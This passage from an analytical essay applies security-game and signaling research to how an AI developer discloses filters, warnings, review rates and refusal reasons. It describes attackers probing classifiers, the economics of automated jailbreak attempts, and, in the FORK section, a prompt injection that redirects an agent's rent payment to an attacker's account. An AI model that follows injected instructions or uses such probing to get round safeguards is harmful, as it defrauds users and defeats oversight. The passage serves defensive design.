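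The statements work by keeping the poacher unsure where the rhinos are, and they never reveal which pasture the ranger is guarding. Rabinovich and colleagues prove that such statements gain the defender nothing if the game is zero-sum or if there is only one possible outside state. With only one state, the defender could reveal only the guard schedule, and an attacker who can still choose any target would use it to find an unguarded one. In their simulations of about 2,500 random games, the benefit grew with the number of outside states and shrank as the two sides' interests became more opposed.

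For an AI developer, the rhinos correspond to tasks on which the model would help an attacker. Private tests may show that its help is useful for one kind of weapon and useless for another. If the developer announces these results, attackers learn where to focus. The results are hard to keep secret in software, where an attacker can run the code the model writes and see whether it works, and easier to keep secret in biology, where checking an answer may take months in a laboratory.

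### Hiding how much protection there is

*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) models a defender that can hide the size of its force. The defender can disguise some of its units, as police do with plainclothes officers, but can't claim units it doesn't have. The paper compares this with the Stackelberg model, where the attacker knows the size of the force.

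In their example, a police station has either one or two patrol units, with equal probability, and three districts to protect. An attack on an unprotected district gains the attacker 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and the police lose the same amount. If the attacked district has a patrol, neither side gains or loses anything. If the police reveal that they have one unit, they do best to send it to A or B with equal probability, and they lose 6 on average. If they reveal that they have two, they cover A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4, and they lose 1.5 on average.

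Now suppose the police always show one unit and disguise any second one, so the attacker can't tell a weak day from a strong day. On weak days the unit still covers A or B, each half the time. On strong days the two units cover both A and B and leave C open. An attack on A or B is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 to the attacker, more than the 2 from attacking C, so the attacker chooses A or B. The police still lose 6 on weak days but nothing on strong days.

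This advantage disappears after a small change to the payoffs. If the police gain 8 from catching an attacker in C, then on strong days they prefer to reveal both units and let the attacker choose C. Their expected payoff is then 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5, compared with 0 under secrecy. Guo and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game the defender always does at least as well with disguise as with public commitment. They also tested random games with 20 targets, varying a parameter from 0.8 to 1, where 0 would mean unrelated payoffs and 1 means a zero-sum game. Secrecy did better only above about 0.93.

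They argue that many real security problems are close enough to zero-sum to explain why police use plainclothes officers. That argument is weaker for deterrence, because the attacker in their model must attack something. Disguise can lead that attacker to a well-protected target, but the model doesn't include the option of not attacking. In the road example, hiding one of three officers would start everyone speeding. An AI developer with an undisclosed layer of monitoring faces the same tradeoff. The hidden layer catches people who would have avoided it had they known about it, but it can deter only those who suspect it exists.

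The benefit of secrecy can also be short-lived. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) studies a defender with private information, such as how much its assets are worth or how well its defenses work. The attacker learns from the defender's signals and from the result of each attack. In the paper's numerical examples, some defenders prefer secrecy even when openness is cheaper, because secrecy makes them look like defenders that interest attackers less. Secrecy helps for at most one period if the attacker learns after each period what the defense was, but it can help for longer if past defenses stay hidden. Earlier work by Zhuang and Bier suggests that a defender without private information should tell the truth.

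### When the attacker's aims are unknown

A defender who knows what the attacker wants can benefit from moving first and in public, because visible protection can steer the attacker to the target whose loss would hurt least. Homeland security researchers disagree about how much of this advantage remains when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants.

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, find that the defender prefers to make its allocation public, even against an unknown attacker. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, find that disclosing defenses brings a considerable advantage only when the government and the terrorist value the targets similarly. When their valuations differ widely, a government that discloses its defenses may overspend on targets it believes the terrorist prizes, or leave low-value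 targets open to a terrorist who prefers them. Under secrecy, the government defends every target, whatever the terrorist's valuations.

An invented example shows how both findings can hold. A defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. The defender loses 10 if an attack on A succeeds and 2 if an attack on B succeeds, and neither side loses anything if an attack fails. The attacker sees what share of the time the guard spends at each target and picks B if the two are equally attractive. The table gives the defender's expected loss for three kinds of attacker.

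| Guard's time at A and B | Attacker values A and B equally | Attacker values A twice as much as B | Attacker wants only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 5/6 and 1/6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A defender who is sure that the attacker values the targets equally should announce an even split, which draws the attack to B. If the attacker might instead value A twice as much, announcing that the guard is at A two thirds of the time and at B one third draws both kinds of attacker to B. Publicity still helps this defender, who doesn't know which attacker is coming but has a complete list of possibilities. An attacker who isn't on the list and wants only A would cause a larger loss under that allocation. If the guard is at A five sixths of the time, the loss is 1.7 whatever the attacker wants or knows, so announcing the allocation gains nothing.

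With enough protection, the defender may not need to know the attacker's aims in such detail. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (Wu, 2018) models a defender who visibly secures facilities before an attacker chooses among them. The attacker always attacks if any vulnerable facility's protection is below a threshold, and never attacks otherwise. The defender still has to estimate the attacker's cost of attacking, because the threshold depends on it.

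### Defenses that move

Some defenders can change a system's configuration instead of adding guards. A *moving-target defense* keeps changing part of the system, such as which server holds a valuable file, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. *A Signaling Game Model for Moving Target Defense* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues) shows that such a defender can sometimes do better by disclosing information about the target's new location.

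In this model, a resource worth 1 sits at one of $n$ locations. The defender either leaves it there or moves it, then may send a signal about where it is. The attacker can attack one location at a cost of $c_a$. Moving the resource costs the defender $c_d(1-p_0)^2$, where $p_0$ is the probability that it stays put, so each equal increase in the probability of moving costs more than the last. The attacker knows the probabilities and the signaling scheme but doesn't see where the resource ends up.

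In an example with three locations, $c_a = 1/3$ and $c_d = 3/2$, the attacker takes the resource if it never moves, and the defender loses 1. If the resource is equally likely to be at each location, an attack succeeds one third of the time, which only offsets $c_a$, so the attacker stays away. The defender then loses 3/2 × (2/3)² = 2/3 from moving the resource.

With signals, the defender's best scheme moves the resource less often but gives it up some of the time. The resource stays where it is with probability 1/2 and moves to each of the other two locations with probability 1/4. When it stays, the defender admits this half the time. In every other case, the defender names one of the other two locations at random. The defender therefore admits that the resource stayed with probability 1/4, and the attacker then takes it. After any other signal, each location has a 1/3 chance of holding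 the resource, so the attacker stays away. The defender's total cost is 1/4 for the losses plus 3/2 × (1/2)² = 3/8 for moving, or 5/8, slightly less than 2/3. The attacker expects 1/4 × (1 − 1/3) = 1/6, the same as from ignoring the signals and always attacking the original location.

Feng and colleagues prove that signaling reduces the defender's cost exactly when

$$
\frac{1}{n} \le c_a < 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2c_d}}.
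$$

The left side requires enough locations. An attacker can always find a location that holds the resource with probability at least $1/n$, so if an attack costs less than that, nothing the defender reveals will stop it. The right side requires a high cost of moving. If an attack costs a lot, or moving costs little, the defender can deter the attacker by moving the resource, without signals. The gain from signals can be larger than in the example. With four locations, $c_a = 0.6$ and $c_d = 6$, the paper's formulas give a cost of 0.74 with signals and 0.96 without.

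If the cost of moving rises linearly instead, signaling never helps. The tradeoff between moves and attacks is then constant, so the defender does best by either moving enough to prevent every attack or not moving at all, and neither plan requires a signal.

An AI developer that rotates classifiers or changes their thresholds is using this kind of defense, and each change can cause new false positives. The condition on $n$ is hard to meet in this setting. If one attempt reduces an attacker's payoff by 1 percent of the value of success, the developer needs at least 100 configurations, each of which defeats the attacks that work on the others. The model also allows only one attack per move, but a jailbreaker can try many times before the next update.

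### What posts and roads mean for AI misuse

In AI misuse, a road corresponds to a kind of harmful task, such as building a pathogen, writing malware or running a scam. A post is intensive protection against one kind of task. The defender's scarce resources are reviewers' hours and the number of false positives it can tolerate. The fine is whatever an attacker loses when stopped, such as an account, time or freedom.

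The analogy helps a developer decide whether to disclose which areas it filters strictly. A developer that can filter strictly in only a few areas gains little by hiding which ones. Someone who expects near-certain failure in biology has a reason not to try, and a legitimate biologist learns why requests fail. The developer can name the area and hide the exact boundary, as the Belgian police do. Anthropic's July 2026 description of its cyber safeguards roughly follows this pattern.

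It fails in several other ways:

- **Penalties are often small.** A speeder who gains 1 and pays a fine of 4 obeys if the chance of a fine is above 25 percent. A blocked attacker gets nothing from the attempt, but may lose only a free account. If that account is worth a tenth of the prize, secret protection has to stop more than 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, of attempts before the attacker gives up. Protection that would be ample on a highway is scarce here.
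- **Roads are not equally dangerous.** Lazear's basic model counts every road the same, so saving two of ten is better than saving none. A developer would accept many more successful scams to prevent one successful pathogen, and should choose its posts by the harm at stake.
- **Attackers can change some things but not others.** Someone who wants a pathogen has no use for a phishing email, so kinds of misuse are a little like eye color. The same person can easily change accounts, wording or AI provider. An announcement may therefore protect the company that makes it without preventing the harm, a possibility that only field evidence can settle.
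- **Testing is cheap.** A driver who finds a police post usually pays for the discovery, while an attacker can often find a filter with a few harmless-looking requests.

The table sets out what each model implies for a defender, along with the condition most likely to fail for an AI service.

| Protection | Attacker's aims | What to announce | Model | Where it may fail for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
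| Scarce | Known | A group of protected targets, as large as the penalty allows, but not the exact posts | Lazear; Eeckhout and colleagues | Attackers move outside the group |
| Ample | Known | The total amount and the penalty, but not the locations | Lazear | Small penalties mean that little protection counts as ample |
| Varies, and the defender can disguise it | Known, and almost directly opposed to the defender's | Only part of the total | Guo and colleagues | Hidden protection doesn't deter people who could stay away |
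| Scarce, with private knowledge of what is worth attacking | Known, and not directly opposed | Vague statements about the targets, with occasional candor | Rabinovich and colleagues | Attackers test the model's abilities themselves |
| Scarce | Unknown, but from a list the defender can write down | The full allocation, designed for everyone on the list | Bier and colleagues | Someone not on the list turns up |
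| Scarce | Unknown, and possibly far from what the defender expects | Nothing about the allocation, which should cover every target | Nikoofal and Zhuang | Probing reveals the allocation anyway |
| Ample | Unknown, but with a known cost of attacking | That every target meets the threshold | Wu | One weak target attracts the attack |
| Movable, at a rising cost | Known | The true configuration some of the time, and a misleading signal otherwise | Feng and colleagues | Attempts are too cheap, or one attack works on many configurations |

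## Making warnings credible to real attackers

In the invented review example, the developer warns 75 of every 100 attack sessions. The warnings work because attackers know that the developer reviews 40 percent of the sessions it warns. But the developer has a reason to depart from that rate, and nothing in the example prevents it from doing so.

### Why a defender wants to warn every time

Suppose attackers have come to trust the scheme. The developer loses 10 in each of the 25 sessions with neither a warning nor a review, an average loss of 2.5 over all 100 sessions. It loses nothing by displaying a warning, so it could warn those 25 attackers too. They would leave, and the loss would fall to zero. The developer could do better still by showing no warning in the 30 reviewed sessions and catching those attackers, for an average gain of 0.3.

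Neither trick keeps working. Attackers learn nothing from a warning if every session gets one, so once they notice this, the average loss returns to 6.7. If the developer warns only the sessions it isn't reviewing, attackers eventually learn to continue after a warning and leave when they see none, and the loss rises to 7.0. Attackers who understand the developer's incentives can work out that an unbound developer would bluff whenever a bluff worked, and ignore its warnings from the start.

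### What can stand in for commitment

Repeated play gives the developer one reason to keep its word. Warning every session lowers the developer's loss by 2.5 per attack session until attackers notice, and raises it by 4.2 per attack session afterwards. A developer that cares about future losses will therefore stick to the scheme if attackers notice quickly.

Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, study a related problem in which an expert repeatedly warns a decision maker about an adversary. The expert wants the decision maker to act on the current warning but also to believe the next one. The adversary can damage the expert's credibility by delaying an attack, so that a justified warning looks like a false alarm. These delays increase "warning fatigue" but also make the expert less tempted to exaggerate.

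A defender who publishes a policy has to choose a scheme that still works when attackers know the rule, though publishing the rule doesn't oblige the defender to follow it. Sayin and Başar design their signals for an attacker who knows how the defender encodes them, and point out that an earlier defense, which relied on a secret encoding, fails completely if the secret gets out.

Automation can make the rule harder to break. If the developer's software picks the sessions to warn before anyone has decided which to review, nobody can add a false warning after seeing where the reviewers are. But the developer could still break the rule when it assigns the reviewers. Attackers leave the warned sessions and continue in the other 25, so the developer would be tempted to send its reviewers there. It would then catch all 25 attackers, but every warning would be false.

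An outside auditor could measure the share of warned sessions that the developer later reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 warned sessions would estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points, enough to tell 40 percent from 30 percent. The auditor could publish the figure without identifying any session, giving attackers information they can't easily get themselves.

### Costly signals and who should pay for them

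A defender can also make a message believable by giving something up or putting something at risk. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a state to show a rival that it will fight. "Burning money" means spending money the state can't get back before any challenge, such as on military exercises. "Burning bridges" means doing something that harms the state only if a rival attacks and the state then backs down, such as staking its reputation on a public threat.

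In their model, a defender holds something that a challenger wants. A strong defender values it enough to fight for it, and a weak one would give it up. Only the defender knows which it is. The challenger knows privately how much it wants the prize, and attacks if

$$
v(1-\mu p) > \mu c,
$$

where $v$ is the prize's value to the challenger, $\mu$ is its belief that the defender is strong, $p$ is the defender's chance of winning a war and $c$ is the war's cost to the challenger.

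In the example behind one of the paper's graphs, the prize is worth 3 to a strong defender and 0.8 to a weak one, $p$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.4. A challenger who is sure the defender is strong attacks only if $v$ is above 1. Since $v$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2.5, this belief deters 40 percent of challengers. A challenger who is sure the defender is weak always attacks.

Without commitment, sending the signal must reduce the defender's payoff enough to discourage imitation. A weak defender who passed for a strong one would keep the prize 40 percent of the time, a benefit of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The strong defender must therefore give up 0.32 of its payoff to prove that it is strong.

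Suppose the defender can commit, before learning its type, to a rule for what each type will do. The rule forbids the weak type from imitating the strong one, so the strong type only needs to act differently from the weak type. It can do that by burning the smallest visible amount, say 0.1.

The defender can save more by choosing which type pays. If it is probably strong, the cheaper rule is for the weak type to burn 0.1 and the strong type to burn nothing. Spending money then reveals weakness, an effect that Sawada and colleagues call the "reversal of meaning". The table shows the average cost when the defender has an 80 percent chance of being strong.

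| Rule | Who pays | Amount | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Strong type | 0.32 | 0.256 |
| Commitment, usual meaning | Strong type | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| Commitment, reversed meaning | Weak type | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The challenger learns the same thing under all three rules, so the chance of war is also the same. Sawada and colleagues prove that the reversed rule is best whenever the defender is more likely to be strong than weak. A defender who turns out to be weak loses 0.1 as well as the prize, but this is rare enough that the risk is worth accepting in advance.

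Burning bridges is better than either form of burning money if the penalty for backing down is large enough. In the example, a penalty of 0.54 is sufficient. A weak defender who bluffed would gain 0.32 on average but lose 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.324, so it doesn't bluff and nobody incurs the penalty. If the largest available penalty is too small, weak defenders sometimes bluff and challengers sometimes test them, which leads to more wars with strong defenders. In that case, committing to a rule for burning money is better, however likely the defender is to be strong.

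Sawada and colleagues suggest making such a commitment through laws and automated systems. They point to the US DEFCON system, which ties threat levels to military preparations planned in advance. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the Soviet Union would read any reduction in readiness as a sign, but he also noted that the alert was wearing out many spare parts.

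For an AI developer, burning a bridge could mean agreeing to pay a large sum if an auditor finds that it reviewed fewer warned sessions than it promised. It would owe nothing as long as it kept its promise. The equivalent of burning money is less obvious, but warnings do drive away legitimate users. The reversal result suggests that a notice with this drawback should go on whichever case is rarer. A developer that reviewed most flagged accounts would then put the notice on the ones it didn't review and leave the rest unmarked. But attackers who hadn't read the rule would probably take the missing notice to mean that they were safe.

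A deeper difference is that the defender in the deterrence model wants the challenger to learn exactly which type it faces, whereas perfectly informative warnings are the worst policy in the review example. Sawada and colleagues assume that challengers vary in how much they want the prize, and that the defender's payoff rises faster and faster as the challenger becomes more convinced that the defender is strong. The defender therefore does better on average when challengers are nearly certain of its type than when they are unsure. In the review example, every attacker gives up once it believes the chance of review is 40 percent, so the developer gains nothing by raising anyone's belief above that. A developer has to judge which description fits its attackers before it adopts either disclosure rule.

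### Schemes that attackers have to work out for themselves

Many attackers will never read a policy or an audit, and will judge warnings by what happened after earlier ones. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver who learns from experience like this. In each round, the receiver sees a signal, acts on an estimate of what it means, and then finds out the truth. The receiver bases the estimate on a count of past outcomes. If 12 of 30 past warnings turned out to be true, the receiver puts the chance that the next one is true at 40 percent.

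The sender does worse than it would with a receiver who knew the scheme. With the sender's payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss after $k$ rounds is at most

$$
\sum_s \sqrt{\frac{p(s)}{k}}\;\frac{\nu_s}{d_s},
$$

where $p(s)$ is how often the sender uses signal $s$, $\nu_s$ measures how uncertain the truth remains after that signal, and $d_s$ is the distance between the correct belief after that signal and the nearest belief at which the receiver would be indifferent between two actions.

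The limit on the loss grows with the number of signals. If all signals are equally common and equally easy to act on, doubling their number doubles the rounds needed to guarantee the same result. Attackers therefore have much more to learn when a developer uses six kinds of warning, each with its own rate of bluffing, than when it uses one.

The limit also grows as beliefs get closer to the point of indifference, which is exactly where the best schemes for perfectly informed attackers put them. In the review example, suppose attackers have learned whether each of a certain number of past warnings was real, and leave if at least 40 percent were. The table shows how this affects the developer's average loss per attack session.

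| False warnings per 30 true ones | Chance of review after a warning | Attackers know the rule | 10 warnings seen | 100 seen | 1,000 seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40% | 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 43% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 35 | 46% | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 50% | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The scheme with 45 false warnings works best against attackers who know the rule, but it doesn't improve as attackers gain experience. Because the true rate is exactly 40 percent, about half of experienced attackers will have seen a slightly lower rate by chance and will ignore the warning. Cutting the false warnings from 45 to 40 makes the defender's expected result 0.5 worse in theory but 1.4 better against attackers who have seen 1,000 warnings. If attackers have seen only 10, the choice of scheme makes little difference.

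Probine and colleagues also prove that signals can take longer to learn than a plain Stackelberg commitment, where the follower only has to learn how often the leader takes each action. With signals, the receiver has to learn how often each signal occurs with each state. In one family of problems with $n$ states and a required accuracy that tightens as $n$ grows, the number of rounds needed grows at least as fast as $n^4$. In matching games without signals, about $n^3 \log n$ rounds are enough.

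They then designed schemes for receivers who learn from experience. In a simulated city, a planner sends alerts about 20 possible incidents to people who want to stay near the center but away from danger. The best scheme for fully informed people relied on four different alerts. A scheme designed for people with 100 rounds of experience relied on two, and it made the best place to go stand out more clearly from the second best.

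Attackers may also weigh risks differently than the standard model assumes. Chen (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver*, considers a receiver who judges each action by the average of its worst outcomes. In the review example, an attacker who considered only the worst half of outcomes would give up at a 20 percent chance of review instead of 40 percent. Chen also shows that combining two signals that lead to the same action can change what such a receiver does, so the argument that one warning works as well as several doesn't always hold. It still holds in the review example, where there are only two states and leaving is always worth zero to the attacker.

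### How people respond to warnings that may be bluffs

In laboratory experiments, people were far less cautious than even the standard model assumes. *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) tested the scheme of Xu and colleagues in an online game. The players were US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each played an employee who steals data from company computers. They earned $1 plus a bonus of 2 cents per point, with the bonus capped at $4.50.

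On each turn, the player saw six computers, two of which had a security analyst watching them. The screen showed the points to be won or lost on each computer and how often an analyst watched it. The player picked a computer, saw either a warning that an analyst was watching or no warning, and then chose to attack or to withdraw for zero points. Each player took 100 turns over four rounds, with different computers in each round.

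The game warned players about every watched computer and, on average, half of the unwatched ones. Warnings therefore appeared on two thirds of turns, and half of them were false. The false warnings brought the expected score for attacking after a warning to zero, so a perfectly rational player who breaks ties in the defender's favor would withdraw after every warning and attack only on the remaining third of turns.

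| Version of the game | Players | Predicted attack rate | Observed attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Warnings, half of them false | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| Same warnings, with the rate of bluffing stated | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

Warnings reduced attacks, but by much less than predicted. After a warning, players attacked almost three quarters of the time, and they were no better than chance at telling true warnings from false ones. The attack rate hardly changed over the four rounds. Almost half the players attacked on more than 95 percent of turns.

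The result is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because a player who attacks after a warning loses nothing on average. Total scores did not differ between the versions of the game. The theory assumes that an indifferent attacker will do what the defender wants, and that assumption failed. A scheme that made attacking after a warning worse on average than withdrawing would depend on it less.

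Showing players exactly how often each warning was false, at the moment they decided, had no effect. They did not seem to use the figure, so a developer's plan to publish its rate of bluffing might not change how attackers behave.

Cranford and colleagues explain the behavior with a computer model of memory. The model predicts an attack's payoff by averaging over similar past attempts, giving more weight to recent ones. It stores each prediction along with the actual result, so when a high prediction is followed by a loss, both enter the average and the next prediction stays fairly high. An earlier version that stored only results attacked after about half of warnings. Storing predictions too raised this to roughly the human rate.

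### Fitting warnings to human behavior

If people learn to ignore warnings, a defender could try sending fewer of them. In *Warning Time*, Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues (2019) propose a "two-way" scheme that does this. It cuts true and false warnings in the same proportion, so a warning is as reliable as before. But some watched computers now show no warning, so an attacker who sees none can no longer be sure of being safe.

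Suppose the defender cuts the warnings in the game by a quarter, so that they appear on half of turns instead of two thirds. An analyst is then watching about one in six of the computers that show no warning. The defender does worse than before against a perfectly rational attacker, so cutting warnings makes sense only if rarer warnings get more people to withdraw.

Cooney, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, using players from Mechanical Turk in the same game. They first collected 17,786 decisions players made after seeing a warning, and trained models to predict when a player would attack. How often a computer displayed warnings was the most important factor in one of these models. In the second round, players attacked after 83 percent of warnings on computers that showed warnings at least 77 percent of the time. The rate was 71 percent on computers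 that showed them somewhat less often, and about 61 percent on those that did so less than 62 percent of the time. Computers with frequent warnings also differed in other ways, so these figures alone don't prove that frequency was the cause.

The comparison between schemes is stronger evidence. The defender did better with any warnings than with none, and better again when it cut all warnings by a quarter. It did best when it used the trained models to set a different frequency for each computer. These schemes kept warnings frequent on unattractive computers, such as one where the attacker could win 5 points or lose 3, and cut warnings by up to half on tempting but risky ones, such as one where the attacker could win 8 points or lose 9.

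Players obeyed warnings more often under the uniform cut than under the fitted schemes. But the uniform cut also left more turns without a warning, and players attacked on more than 96 percent of those. Making it somewhat risky to attack when there was no warning barely discouraged anyone. The benefit came from players taking warnings more seriously, and the defender had to weigh this against the extra turns without warnings.

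Cooney and colleagues also tried adjusting only how often warnings were false. That scheme sent too many warnings, and the defender did worse than with the original scheme. The most successful scheme sent fewer warnings in the first three rounds, then returned to the original frequency in the fourth, when players had become more willing to withdraw. A developer could similarly keep warnings rare until they have a record of being true.

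In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues adapted the warnings to each player. Every warning in the first ten turns was true. After each block of ten turns, a program estimated whether the player still trusted the warnings and chose either a truthful block or one with bluffs for the next ten. Among 99 players, attacks fell, but the defender gained only slightly, because a truthful block leaves every unwatched computer open to attack.

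About 44 percent of those players attacked at least 95 percent of the time, even though the program gave them almost nothing but true warnings. Attacking after a true warning always lost points, so they were not indifferent between attacking and holding back. In a survey afterwards, almost a quarter of this group wrote that they had ignored the warnings. More honest warnings can't deter people who ignore them, so the defender has to stop those attackers with protection.

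Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, found, mostly by accident, a different way to make players more cautious. They wanted to simulate attackers who miss some warnings and imagine others, so they removed 30 percent of the game's scheduled warnings and added false ones on 10 percent of the turns that should have had none. The 101 players attacked less often than those in the original game, and included fewer people who attacked on nearly every turn.

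The players kept attacking after silence and withdrew more often after warnings, although the researchers had expected those caught without a warning to become wary of silence. The instructions had told players that a message without a warning was always true, so they may have thought being caught was an error and started to worry about warnings in general. By the last two rounds, the defender's results were about the same as in the original game. A real developer could reproduce the effect only by misinforming people about its own rule.

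All these players risked a few cents and had no skill in computer intrusion. Real attackers can lose much more, which should make them more careful, but they may also be more determined. Cranford and colleagues warn that professionals might cope better with unreliable signals than their players did.

### Skilled attackers who know about deception

In the Tularosa study (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019), more than 130 professional red teamers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, spent two days trying to break into a computer network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants that it might. This produced four groups, including one that was warned about possible decoys when there were none.

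Ferguson-Walter and colleagues reported in 2021 that combining real decoys with a statement about deception had the greatest effect on attackers, compared with a group that had neither. Knowing that deception was possible did not cancel the effect of the decoys in this study, although a defender might expect such a statement to help attackers avoid them.

The statement differed from the warnings in the online game in two ways. It covered the whole network, so it didn't show attackers which machines to avoid, and the decoys gave them evidence that it was true. The study measured how much progress participants made once they had started attacking. They had agreed to attack before they heard the statement, so the study doesn't show that such a statement keeps attackers away.

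### Attackers that are programs

None of these experiments used an automated attacker. A program that sends jailbreak attempts doesn't get nervous or grow tired of warnings, so the effects of human memory and mood may not carry over. The nearest model is the receiver described by Probine and colleagues, which counts outcomes and takes whichever action looks better. An agent built on a language model might behave like that receiver, like the people in the online game, or like neither, so a developer would have to test it.

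Even an attacker that can't be discouraged has a budget. Each attempt uses computing time and puts an account at risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that one attempt in 500 succeeds when nobody reviews it and that a success is worth $10,000, so an unreviewed attempt is worth $20 on average. An attempt costs $1 in computing, and a review stops it and leads to the loss of a $30 account. If $r$ is the chance of review, the program should continue as long as

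$$
20(1-r) - 30r - 1 > 0,
$$

which means as long as $r$ is below 38 percent. If a new account costs $5, the limit rises to 76 percent, and if accounts are free, to 95 percent. The price of a new account therefore largely decides whether an honest warning can stop the program.

Running costs can also deter an attacker who would otherwise break even on average. People in the online game often attacked in this situation, but a program that weighs costs exactly would stop if the next attempt cost even a cent. It could also take into account a published rate of bluffing, which the human players ignored.

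Programs can easily abandon warned sessions until they reach one without a warning. In the review example, the warnings then add only three wasted sessions to each attack. A two-way scheme makes this tactic less attractive because the developer also reviews some silent sessions. If the developer cuts its warnings by a quarter, it reviews about 17 percent of silent sessions, and its loss to an attacker using this tactic falls from 10 to 8.1. Sending no warnings is still better, unless new sessions are expensive to open or easy to link to earlier ones.

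A program can collect 1,000 outcomes much faster than a person can, and many copies can pool their results. An automated attacker would soon find out if a warning was only just worth obeying, which favors simple schemes with a clear margin. The attacker can count only the outcomes it sees, so delaying bans by days slows its discovery of which sessions the developer reviewed, but also leaves it with little evidence that the reviews are real. A developer that delays bans therefore has to rely more on published, audited figures to make its warnings believable.

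## Writing the refusal message

A refusal message reaches people after their request has failed, whereas a warning reaches them while they can still turn back. The refusal may show them how to change their next request, which helps an attacker as well as a biology teacher who was wrongly blocked. The message can state up to five things: that the service refused, the broad category, the specific reason, what the service would allow, and how to appeal or get verified access.

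### What each part gives to each reader

Stating that the service refused tells a wrongly blocked user that the failure was not an outage, so they can look for help elsewhere. It does the defender very little harm, because an attacker can usually already see that the help didn't arrive. The exception is a request whose answer is hard to check, where a company might be tempted to pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page about its Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, Anthropic promises users a visible notice whenever a blocked request goes to a less capable model, and a label on the response naming the model that wrote it.

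Naming the broad category of a blocked request lets the user judge whether the block makes sense. Anthropic's page lists four categories: cybersecurity, biology, the development of frontier language models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. The company asks users to report blocks that seem unrelated to any of them. An attacker who openly asked for malware learns nothing from the word "cybersecurity", but one who disguised the request learns that the disguise failed and how the classifier categorized the request. Naming one of four categories conveys at most two bits, equivalent to the answers to two yes-or-no questions, and usually much less because attackers already know what they asked for.

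The list of categories is often public anyway. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a version of the company's rules for model behavior that was meant to cover every reason its models should refuse.

Giving the specific reason for a block, such as the phrase or rule that triggered it, helps the attacker and the teacher in the same way. Suppose one of ten details in a request set off the filter. Someone who changes one detail at a time needs 5.5 attempts on average to find it, but only one if the message gives the reason. If each attempt carries a 5 percent chance of losing the account, knowing the reason cuts an attacker's total risk from about 24 percent to 5 percent. It also saves the teacher four or five frustrating attempts on average.

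Users especially need to know the reason for a refusal when it was triggered by something they didn't write. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A message could name the source, such as an attached file, without naming the phrase or the rule. This would still narrow an attacker's search, but less than giving the full reason would.

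A refusal is often most useful to someone with a legitimate aim when it says what the service would allow. In an example from the October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The assistant should decline, then offer information on appealing the insurer's decision or finding a patient advocate. An attacker gains little from such an offer if the company would give the same help to anyone. Offering something very similar to the forbidden request is riskier because it shows an attacker how close to that request they can get.

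Even a harmless-looking alternative can be misused. OpenAI wants its models to refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but to tell a shopkeeper which methods to watch for. It accepts that thieves can use the advice for shopkeepers too, and relies on its usage policies, which allow action against accounts, to deal with them.

A route for appeals or verified access gives a wrongly blocked user something to do besides rewording the request. An attacker also learns about the route but has to provide evidence to use it, and a false application leaves a record that the company can connect to later attempts. Appeals must not reveal the specific reason for a block on request, or attackers will appeal every block to learn it.

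### FORK: refusals that the attacker also reads

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker reads every refusal and adapts. It studied AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a calendar or a banking app. A second model, called a *guardrail*, approves or rejects each action and reply before it takes effect. When it rejects one, the agent, the user and the attacker can all read the guardrail's message.

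The paper has two threat models. In the "verified-user" model, an honest user gives the agent a task, and an attacker in the middle can alter the user's messages and the results the agent's tools return. The guardrail has a protected copy of the user's original request. In the "rogue-user" model, the user is the attacker, so the guardrail has no honest request to use for comparison. Man and colleagues define a message as safe in the verified-user model if it helps the agent finish the user's task without raising the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding.

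In their main example, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The real notice raises the rent from €1,100 to €1,200, but an attacker has added a different bank account. The agent tries to change both the amount and the account, and the guardrail rejects the change. The table compares three messages the guardrail could then send.

| Style | Content of the message | Effect on the user's task | Effect on the attack |
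|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | "This request can't be completed as-is." | The agent gives up on the rent increase | The attacker learns only that the change failed |
| Explanatory | The new account appears only in the notice, and a recurring payment's recipient must appear in at least two transaction records | The agent looks for a second record | The attacker forges one and gets the rent |
| FORK | The last rent payment was transaction 7, to the old account, and the request covers its amount but not its recipient | The agent changes only the amount | The attacker gets no condition to satisfy |

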